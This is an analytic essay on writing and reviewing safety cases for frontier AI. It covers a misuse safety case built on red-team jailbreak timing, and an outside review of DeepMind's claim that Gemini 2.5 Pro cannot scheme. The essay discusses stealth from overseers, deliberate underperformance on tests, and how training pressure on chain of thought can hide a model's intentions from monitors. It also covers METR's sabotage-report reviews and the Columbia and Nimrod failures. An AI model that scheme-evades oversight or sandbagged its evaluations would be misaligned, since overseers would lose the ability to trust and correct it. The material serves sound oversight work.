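*Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) is similar. A diagram starts with a top-level goal, such as "the system doesn't lead to a catastrophe", and breaks it into smaller goals. The bottom level consists of "solutions", which are references to data or results. GSN has symbols for goals that still need support, so readers can see where an argument is unfinished. It can also mark where the writer has stated their confidence separately.

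Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. This shows that engineers can use the notation on complicated systems, but not that executives understand an argument better as a diagram. Feakins and colleagues' own GSN example covers only two hazards (a model that hides its real aims and a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction), and they still added a written walkthrough.

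Using a notation also doesn't guarantee that the writer will supply a warrant. In one published CAE template for frontier AI, Feakins and colleagues found a claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, supported directly by evidence with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

A standard template fixes the headings and their order, so readers who see many reports learn where to look and can easily notice an empty section on defeaters. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written from the perspective of an imaginary developer, has headings for what a report on a model should contain and when the developer should update the report. The framework draws mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice.

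People may fill in a template without thinking. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety case arguments into fixed standards, because the arguments have to suit the particular system and its use. An open prompt such as "the main doubts about this result" lets writers address their own system, whereas a list of doubts supplied in advance may keep them from looking for others.

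A handoff document can combine a template for the headings, a small diagram of the main claims, and prose explaining the warrants that a reader is most likely to question.

### From a test result to a level of risk

In the 27-of-50 example, somebody must have chosen 60% as the alert threshold. The memo leaves out how much more dangerous a model is at 66% than at 54%, and for many tests nobody knows. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has worked on this problem for *safeguards*, the measures that stop people from misusing a model. Its paper *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* covers what testers should measure about a safeguard and what result corresponds to a given level of risk.

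*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the institute and outside researchers, works through one possible answer. The example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold, because it can't argue that the assistant is too weak to be dangerous.

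The developer first pays a *red team*, people who try to get past the safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each red-team member takes to get useful answers to them. Banning accounts during the test would slow the work, so the developer measures the delay from bans separately and adds it to the recorded times.

This gives a number of days, which isn't yet a risk. To get from one to the other, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an *uplift model*:

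expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage if an attempt succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of success after spending time *t*. The developer calculates the harm with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant, and the difference is the *uplift*.

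Safeguards affect the result by slowing people down. Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests per day, and getting past the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) extra days. Then

*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days).

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some will have given up by then.

The numbers in this example are invented. A novice needs answers to 300 requests and makes 10 per day, so they would need 30 days with an assistant that has no safeguards. Based on the red team's results, the safeguards add 60 days. Only people who get all the answers can succeed, and each of them has a 10% chance. There are 20 attempts per year, and each success causes $1 billion in damage.

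| | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 2% | 0.04 | $40 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.80 | $800 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5% | 0.10 | $100 million |

The uplift is $760 million without safeguards and $60 million with them. If the threshold is $100 million, the safeguarded assistant passes.

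But suppose that 10% of attempts last 90 days, instead of 5%. The expected damage with safeguards doubles to $200 million and the uplift rises to $160 million, so the assistant fails. The red team's result is the same in both cases, but the verdict changes because the surveyed experts' estimate of how patient attackers are is different. A handoff document that reports only the red team's 60 days omits the estimate that determines the verdict.

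Clymer and colleagues also plan for what happens after release. The red team keeps working, and if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that gets past the safeguards on any request, suddenly appearing. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attempts to cause harm take a long time. They acknowledge that the argument would not work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

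The safety case is an outline of nested claims, each with its evidence. One entry shows how much can depend on a warrant. In normal use, the developer *patches* the safeguards (updates them to block tricks it has discovered) every 24 hours. In the test, it also patches them after every three harmful requests that a red-team member gets answered. This seems like a flaw, because it makes the safeguards look stronger in the test than they are in reality.

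Clymer and colleagues still call the change conservative, because experts judge that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day. If novices could make good use of ten, the test overstates the protection. Because the reason is in the outline, a reader who knows how novices work can challenge it.

Elsewhere, the only evidence listed at four points is "Expert assessment", including for the claim that the harmful requests represent what real users would ask. That is acceptable in a worked example, but a real developer would have to say who the experts were and explain their reasoning.

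Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also uses the same number of attempts and the same damage per success with and without the assistant, so it leaves out the added risk if the assistant leads more people to try or makes a successful attack more destructive. They think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. The example supports this at least in part, because including the estimate of attackers' patience in the formula lets anyone see how much the result depends on it.

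### Starting before the tests

Feakins and colleagues object to work of this kind on more basic grounds, arguing that safety cases for frontier AI have departed so far from established practice that they have lost much of what made safety cases useful. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case when they start developing a system and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Safety cases for frontier AI mostly address whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and Feakins and colleagues include the misuse example among those that barely cover development or omit it.

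They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions at every stage of design. Testing only confirms this. Nobody would accept that an aircraft is safe because it didn't crash during the tests. By contrast, the misuse example starts with an assistant that already has dangerous knowledge. In a case that began earlier, the developer would have to explain why it didn't keep that knowledge out, for instance by filtering the training data.

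The objection also affects how much anyone should trust these documents. The long use of safety cases in other industries, which advocates of AI safety cases often cite, is evidence only for the methods those industries used. AI developers who use different methods under the same name can't claim that record. Feakins and colleagues add that none of the AI safety case work they cite had undergone formal peer review.

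In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review of the wider field, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) agree that emerging practices for frontier AI often diverge from established risk management and may even undermine it. They left out recording and reporting to keep the review manageable, so it offers little guidance on the handoff document.

AI developers have an excuse for relying on tests of the finished model, which may be the best evidence available. An aircraft engineer can calculate what a stronger wing will do, but nobody can yet predict with similar confidence how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many of the quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for frontier AI. They still want developers to record the decisions they made during development and the risks that remained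 after each one.

Their objection about timing applies even to a one-page memo. If the team in the 27-of-50 example had decided before the test how to treat a software crash, nobody could suspect it of choosing the rule to get a pass. The decision, the claim, the test conditions and most of the warrants don't depend on the results, so the team can write them before the test. Doing so also leaves less room for confirmation bias, because the writer doesn't yet know which argument they will need.

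### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has the most detailed public list of what a developer of general-purpose AI (GPAI) should report. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also show compliance in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

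A company that signs this chapter must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. Measure 7.2, "Reasons for proceeding", requires three things:

- a "detailed justification" for why the model's systemic risks (the Code's term for its large-scale risks) are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which this justification "would no longer hold"
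- a description of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision.

The second of these is a list of lapse conditions. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses very similar wording. The rest of the Model Report covers most of the nine items above, with some gaps.

| Item | What the Code asks for in a Model Report |
|---|---|
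| Decision | How the company decided to proceed |
| Claim | That the systemic risks are acceptable, with details of the safety margins |
| System and conditions | Model versions, expected use, elicitation, and the access and resources that testers had |
| Results | All results relevant to the risks, how testers scored them, comparisons with humans where applicable, and at least five random samples from each relevant test |
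| Warrants | A justification of the overall conclusion, but not explicitly of each step |
| Assumptions | Assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems |
| Defeaters | The limitations of safeguards, but no list of doubts and their status |
| Disagreement | No explicit request, although the company must include available reports from outside evaluators |
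| Lapse conditions | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification fails |

The random samples are meant to let readers interpret the results for themselves. They would help with the 27-of-50 example, but not reliably. If six of the 50 attempts ended in a software crash, a random sample of five has only a 49% chance of including at least one of them. The Code also lets the AI Office, the Commission body that receives the reports, ask for more samples. A sample of 20 would raise the chance to 96%, but the AI Office would first need a reason to ask for it.

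The Code also lets a company that is short of time deliver its full report up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any major changes to the overall risk landscape. The detailed test results can therefore come after the reasons, whereas in many handoffs inside companies the score comes first.

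The Model Report is for a regulator, however, and the company's own decision maker may never use it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises another part of the Code, under which companies decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. But the reporting rules don't require the decision maker to read the report first. The report has to describe how the company reached its decision, so the company must write at least that part afterwards. It could also write the whole justification afterwards, which would risk the kind of rationalising that Leveson warns about.

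A company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its justification. The Code's examples include one of the lapse conditions the company listed coming true, a material change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident or near miss, and new developments that cast doubt on the tests. If the company plans to change a model already on the market in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months, even if nothing else triggers an update.

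This gives companies a reason to keep their conditions vague, since a vague condition is rarely clearly met. The condition "if the model's capabilities change materially" adds nothing, because the Code already covers it. For the safeguarded assistant above, a useful condition would be that the red team finds a way to get all 300 answers with fewer than 60 days of extra work. The company's staff could check that every week, and a regulator could ask to see the figures.

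## Having independent reviewers test the reasoning

The people who write a handoff document are badly placed to notice what is missing from it, because they already know what they meant. An independent reviewer has only the document and whatever answers the company will give. Take the company in the earlier example, which claims that its staff can take a model offline within a day because a drill in March took six hours. A reviewer could test this claim in five steps:

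1. Restate the claim exactly. Does "offline" include copies that customers run on their own servers? If the company and the reviewer read the word differently, they will be arguing about different claims.
2. Check each warrant. The company has to explain why the drill represents a real emergency. If it gives only the drill and the conclusion, the reviewer records the warrant as missing and doesn't make one up on the company's behalf.
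3. List the defeaters, including the company's own, and note which ones the company has answered.
4. Weigh the evidence. How much more likely is a six-hour drill if the claim is true than if it is false? Staff who knew about the drill a week ahead would probably have done well either way, so the result counts for little.
5. Build a counter-case, the best argument that the evidence doesn't justify the conclusion. Here it might be that the company has only tested a shutdown that everyone expected and that cost it nothing. This doesn't prove that a real shutdown would fail.

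### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues tested that argument using Assurance 2.0 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

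Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody's first impression could influence the others. Later, two of them checked the logic. Each took one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work.

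The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both *stealth* at the level of the most skilled humans (the ability to act without its overseers noticing) and at least basic *situational awareness* (knowing what it is and what setting it is in, and being able to use that knowledge).
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them.

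If a model needs both abilities, showing that it lacks either one is enough. The reviewers doubted that it needs both, because the setting where it works might make up for a missing ability. They recommended that Google DeepMind show that the model lacked both.

Suppose, as an invented example, that experts are 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two judgements are independent. If severe harm requires both abilities, the model has a 96% chance of being safe, because there is only a 4% chance that it has both. If either ability is enough, the model is safe only if it lacks both, and the same test results give a 64% chance.

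The reviewers found little evidence for the first branch. Google DeepMind labelled one piece of evidence "expert consensus", but the sources it cited showed at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. They did not establish how much situational awareness a model would need to cause severe harm.

Another claim was that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had labelled the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems to employees. They gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes,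 and the firm lost more than $460 million.

CrowdStrike's update is a counterexample to the claim as worded. But both cases were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage by an employee, which is probably what Google DeepMind had in mind.

### What the reviewers had to supply

Much of the reviewers' work went into supplying things they would have expected to find in the safety case.

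| Missing or unclear | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|
| The decision the case was meant to support | Listed 14 possible purposes, then judged it as support for a deployment decision |
| A definition of severe harm | Wrote their own: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident |
| A description of the system | Built a model of it with 11 components, including tools, memory, monitors and human reviewers |
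| Where the company would use the system | Considered two readings of "internal deployment": Google DeepMind alone, or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| How thorough the evidence needed to be | Made their own assessment and concluded that the stakes called for very rigorous evidence |
| How long the conclusion would hold | Recommended events that should trigger a new assessment |
| Warrants linking the evidence to the claims | Listed the gaps as defeaters |

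These gaps affect the verdict. Under the reviewers' definition, for example, Knight Capital's loss isn't a severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike case counts against the claim about human oversight. If the threshold were $400 million, both cases would count. Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that, until society agrees on a definition, the company has to state which harms its safety case covers.

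The description of the system matters because Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of the 11 components, the language model. A model with tools and a memory of earlier sessions may be able to do things that the same model can't do without them.

The main claim also varied within the document. In the diagram, Google DeepMind claimed the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The abstract's wording was "almost certainly incapable", and most of the text addressed only harm through scheming. Someone who read only the diagram might think the case also covered people misusing the model.

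Google DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but it set no measurable condition for when the conclusion would lapse. The reviewers saw a problem with this because developers want their models to plan well and to understand the setting they work in, which makes the models more useful. During those four months, the company would therefore be working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe.

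The published list of defeaters has 20 entries, half of which Google DeepMind had already raised. The company called its own doubts important but expected the safety case to hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that it had accepted them as residual doubts. But it had not estimated the risk from each doubt or explained why that risk was acceptable, so a decision maker would know about the doubts but not why the company had set them aside.

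### Moderate support for the narrow claims, weak support for the broad one

The reviewers weighed each test result by asking whether it was more likely if a claim was true than if it was false. The answer depends on the claim. Suppose someone fails a written driving test in a language they barely speak. This is fairly good evidence that they would fail the same test again, but poor evidence that they can't drive.

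The reviewers rated the support for three claims about each ability.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters in real use | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability that matters in real use | Weak | Weak |

The safety case depends on the claim in the last row, which has the least support. A model might fail a test of situational awareness because it gave up too early or handled its tools badly. It might also do better in real use, where it can learn about its setting over many sessions, since most of the tests lasted only one.

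Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a setting before it could finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. As with the three low scores in the earlier example, this overlap makes the evidence weaker. If each failure favoured the company's claim by 2 to 1, 11 independent failures would together favour it by 2,048 to 1, but three would favour it by only 8 to 1.

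The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported Google DeepMind's claim. In their view, two others counted slightly against it, and the fifth depended so much on planning and other skills that failing it was weak evidence about stealth.

The reviewers published ratings in words because they thought any numbers would be highly subjective and the test results overlapped. The two people who did the weighing found it a valuable way to examine the evidence from several angles, but didn't find the ratings themselves directly useful. They recommend the exercise only if there is time for it.

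### The three counter-cases

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases. One challenged the use of test results to show that an ability is absent. In high-hazard industries, engineers may have to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is around one in a billion. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, they would need about three billion trials without a failure, even under ideal conditions. The reviewers also objected that Google DeepMind had given no argument for ruling out that a model might deliberately underperform on tests, though it had acknowledged the possibility.

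Another counter-case concerned human oversight, on which much of the safety case depends. Google DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, who could step in, or how quickly, so readers could not judge whether the oversight would be good enough for the argument to hold.

The last counterargument was that testing a product is never enough by itself. Developers update models often, and a result for one version may not apply to the next unless the company controls and retests every change. Decision makers also need evidence about the organisation, such as whether anyone has the authority to stop a commercially important release.

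### How much weight the review can bear

The safety case may not have been meant to support a release. Google DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company's Frontier Safety Framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers couldn't tell from the two documents whether the case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was research, and they held it to the standard for a deployment decision. If it was exploratory research, many of the gaps are to be expected, and the review shows only that nobody should use the case as it stands to justify a deployment.

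The reviewers also credited Google DeepMind with setting out its argument, publishing its tests and listing some of its own doubts, which is more than most developers do when they justify a deployment. They considered the shortcomings typical of the field, and worried that criticism like theirs might discourage companies from publishing safety cases, since companies can avoid it by not publishing.

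Following advice from Nancy Leveson, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This counteracts the authors' confirmation bias but may bias the reviewers in the opposite direction. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, also helped develop Assurance 2.0, and some of the criticisms are that the case breaks the conventions of that approach and its notation. A reader can accept that "severe harm" needs a definition without accepting those conventions.

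It isn't clear how much the structured method added. The reviewers reported that they had already noted many of their eventual findings as doubts when they first read the case, a week after studying the method. Readers with more experience in AI, testing and safety engineering noticed more problems right away. A company with only two weeks could probably get a good part of the benefit by having several experienced people read its case separately and then combine their doubts.

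Closer contact would also have saved time. The reviewers wrote that they could then have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material instead of reconstructing it themselves.

### When reviewers can see unpublished material

METR had much more access when it reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on *sabotage*, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote mainly about Claude Opus 4. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because they estimated the level of risk without arguing that it met a target set in advance.

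For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, and the evidence it had used to conclude that the model had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that an outsider would otherwise have to take on trust, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability and that the model had no unusual features METR didn't know about.

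METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down while still having them, which would falsely reassure people who monitor the reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, but when METR asked for details, it investigated further and found that this might not be true. It then revised parts of the report.

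METR found the mistake by asking a follow-up question about one warrant, not by running a test. It had also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was largely consistent with the company's answers, but a single interview is weak evidence that nothing was misrepresented.

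An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. Bowman and colleagues said the drafting and the two reviews led them to revise their threat models substantially and supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. They did not accept every criticism, and they published without waiting for everyone to agree.

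In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and the company revised the report by 3 March, removing two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what changed.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), some issues were also settled in private correspondence, so the public can't follow the reasoning on them. For example, Anthropic had reported that the new model was much less likely than earlier ones to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR objected that this meant little unless the company knew the cause. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR withdrew the objection, but the review doesn't include the explanation.

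Private information did not always help Anthropic. In one test, the model was better than its predecessors at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

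| | Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case | Anthropic's 2025 pilot | Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months, about four person-months | 69 days from first draft to publication | 29 days from first draft to publication |
| Contact with the company | One clarification, and a chance to comment on a draft | Written answers, calls and one staff interview | Answers to more than two dozen questions |
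| Unpublished evidence | None | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist answers and more | Unredacted report, draft internal review and correspondence |
| Company's control over publication | None mentioned | Check for confidential material, no changes made | Power of veto, one minor point reworded |
| Conclusion | The argument doesn't justify the claim | The risk is very low | The risk is very low but not negligible |

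Google DeepMind's reviewers judged an argument and did not estimate the risk, so the last row does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the more dangerous model. Many of their doubts remained open because nobody was available to answer them, and Google DeepMind may have had good answers to some. METR could ask Anthropic questions and also used its own tests of Anthropic's models, but it still disagreed with parts of the reasoning. In the Opus 4.6 review, it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful aims from the company's assessment.

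### Redaction and controlled access

Some material has to stay secret, but readers can still learn what it was for. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to disclose that additional evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it where possible. A notice that follows this advice might read:

> We have removed half a page here to protect trade secrets. The removed text compares the computing power behind this model and the previous one, and is our main evidence that the new model is not much more capable. If the difference were twice as large, we would withdraw that claim. An outside reviewer has read it and agrees with our conclusion.

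A black bar marked "trade secret" would hide the same facts, but a reader would not know which claim depended on them.

Similarly, in the 2025 pilot, Anthropic redacted its estimate of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Claude Opus 4. METR thought the redaction was justified, but pointed out that its view of the model's abilities depended partly on this estimate and asked Anthropic to summarise what was missing. The final report disclosed that METR had received an estimate, which METR could not directly verify.

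METR judges redactions by asking what kind of material is missing, whether the stated reason is right, whether the company's interest outweighs the public's, and whether the missing material affects any of METR's disagreements with the report. The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR accepted all five, although it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. It would also have labelled the public-safety redaction as partly for the company's operational security.

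This check covers only the passages that a company has marked as removed. Anthropic also gave METR information in correspondence that was not in the report, and METR did not assess whether each piece belonged there. A company could therefore leave awkward evidence out of its report from the start and still pass a redaction review.

A reviewer can also vouch for redactions as a whole. At the beginning of its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR (2026) stated that, except where noted, no redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. This statement gives readers grounds to defer to METR. They still have to trust its judgement of what is important, but they don't have to wonder whether the conclusions depend on redacted information that METR didn't mention.

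How much access reviewers need depends on the decision. Barrett and colleagues think trusted reviewers should ideally run tests themselves, read transcripts, watch the monitoring systems at work, and see how results change with different prompts. If a company can't allow this, it should at least provide a detailed description of the system, sample logs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the safeguards were in use. They also suggest that developers identify the weakest parts of their argument, and that reviewers form their own opinion before looking at the developer's answer.

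### When Anthropic requires an outside review

Anthropic has promised to work towards regular, public outside reviews of its Risk Reports, and calls this an experiment. Its policy requires a review when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. It does so if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is probably behind a doubling in the pace of progress. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

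Since the second situation requires both conditions, neither a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold nor a fully public report on a model above it needs outside review unless the Trust requests one. Exempting public reports makes some sense, because anyone can review them. But the Google DeepMind case was public too, and six people took three months to work through it, so publishing a report doesn't guarantee that anyone will put in that much work.

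The terms for reviewers address several weaknesses of the METR pilots. Reviewers must have experience with dangerous-capability tests and no financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. A rule that Anthropic added in April 2026 requires the Trust to approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, although Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. They must protect confidential information, but Anthropic can't otherwise restrict what they publish. In the 2026 pilot reviews, it could have vetoed publication.

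The schedule is tight, since Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days. The Opus 4.6 sabotage review took 29 days, but the 2025 pilot took 69. Each covered one kind of risk, while a full Risk Report covers several. A reviewer who is short of time will probably skip the slow parts, such as following up on the company's answers, which is how METR found the mistake about the chain of thought.

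The review also comes late. The board and the Trust normally receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the Trust. A reviewer who finds a missing warrant can therefore influence the next decision, but usually not the one that relied on the report. Anthropic hopes to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust see the report, and may require this later.

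Separately, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That review does not cover the substance of its decisions. A company could pass by writing its reports on time, collecting comments and sending everything to the right people, even if nobody had checked whether the evidence supported the reports' conclusions.

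## Shortening the case for executives and boards

A full safety case can run to a hundred pages, and a board may have half an hour for it, so someone has to shorten it. Each manager who passes it on may then shorten it again. Official inquiries into a lost spacecraft, a lost aircraft and the case for a war traced in detail how experts' findings reached senior readers and what was lost along the way. Sometimes the writers ran out of space. In other cases, somebody wanted a particular answer or held back what they knew, and a better template helps much less with those problems than with a lack of space.

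### The foam that hit Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth about two weeks later, and all seven astronauts died. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team had tried to work out how bad the damage was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces their findings up to the managers who had to decide what to do.

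The engineers relied on Crater, a computer model that predicts how deeply debris will cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. One of their slides had the headline "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A busy manager would probably take this to mean that the real damage was likely milder than predicted. Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting information, pointed out in an analysis the Board printed that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, not the predicted damage.

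The most important fact was at the bottom of the slide. The foam had an estimated volume of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the 3-cubic-inch test debris used to calibrate the model. (Later analysis reduced this to 400 times.) Crater's predictions for debris of that size therefore meant very little, whether reassuring or alarming. Tufte suggested retitling the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

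The slide contained 11 simple sentences arranged in six levels, and the low position of the last line made it look like a detail. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings ranging from a barely detectable effect to the 640-fold difference. The engineers had disclosed the problem, but the layout and compressed wording made it easy to miss.

The briefing also got shorter as it moved up the management chain. The engineers cut it considerably to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. At the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions during the flight, it took three minutes.

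Recordings of the meetings also show the team's leader hurrying towards a conclusion she had already reached, that the foam was not a "safety-of-flight" issue. Managers had turned down the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence that could have shown it. Worried engineers at two NASA centres emailed colleagues about the foam, but the emails never reached the Mission Management Team.

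A better headline would not have fixed any of this. The breach was also in a panel on the wing's front edge, not the tiles, so even a very clear slide about tiles would not have located it. But the managers would have learned from such a slide that nobody knew how bad the damage was, which was a good reason to get the pictures.

Reasons can also disappear through repetition. Foam had hit a shuttle on an earlier flight, and managers justified the next launch by restating old assessments. They didn't discuss the incident at the review before Columbia's launch. After foam hit Columbia, the leader of the Mission Management Team asked to see the reasoning behind the earlier decision to keep flying, and called it "lousy" in an email.

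Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* notes that not everyone accepts Tufte's analysis or his general hostility to PowerPoint. The crucial line is certainly easier to spot once one knows how the flight ended. But the Board also complained that NASA officials kept giving it similar slides in place of technical reports, and a reader who doubts a slide needs a full document to check it against.

### The Nimrod's open hazards

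In September 2006, a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the independent inquiry, attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

The aircraft, Nimrod XV230, had a safety case. BAE Systems, a defence company, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. According to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added. The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft,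 H73, was in both.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. The inquiry concluded that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. The project team failed to read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team later rated hazard H73 as "Tolerable".

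This was concealment, and the customer and the adviser made it easy. A short summary would have been more useful than the thick reports if it had included the sentence "40% of the hazards are still open, including a possible fuel fire next to a hot pipe." Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the qualities his report recommended, including "succinct", "easy to understand" and "document-lite".

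People involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Budget pressure also played a part. The inquiry's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a 3% cut in the defence budget and a goal of saving 20% of costs in the organisation that supported the aircraft. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised.

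A simple precaution against this kind of concealment is to include a fixed line in every summary for the number of doubts refuted, accepted and still open. A writer can leave an awkward fact out of free text without technically lying. With a fixed line, the writer has to give the number of open doubts, leave a visible blank or write something false. For an AI model, the line might be "31 doubts: 19 refuted, 5 accepted with reasons, 7 open", followed by the most serious open doubt.

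### The Iraq dossier

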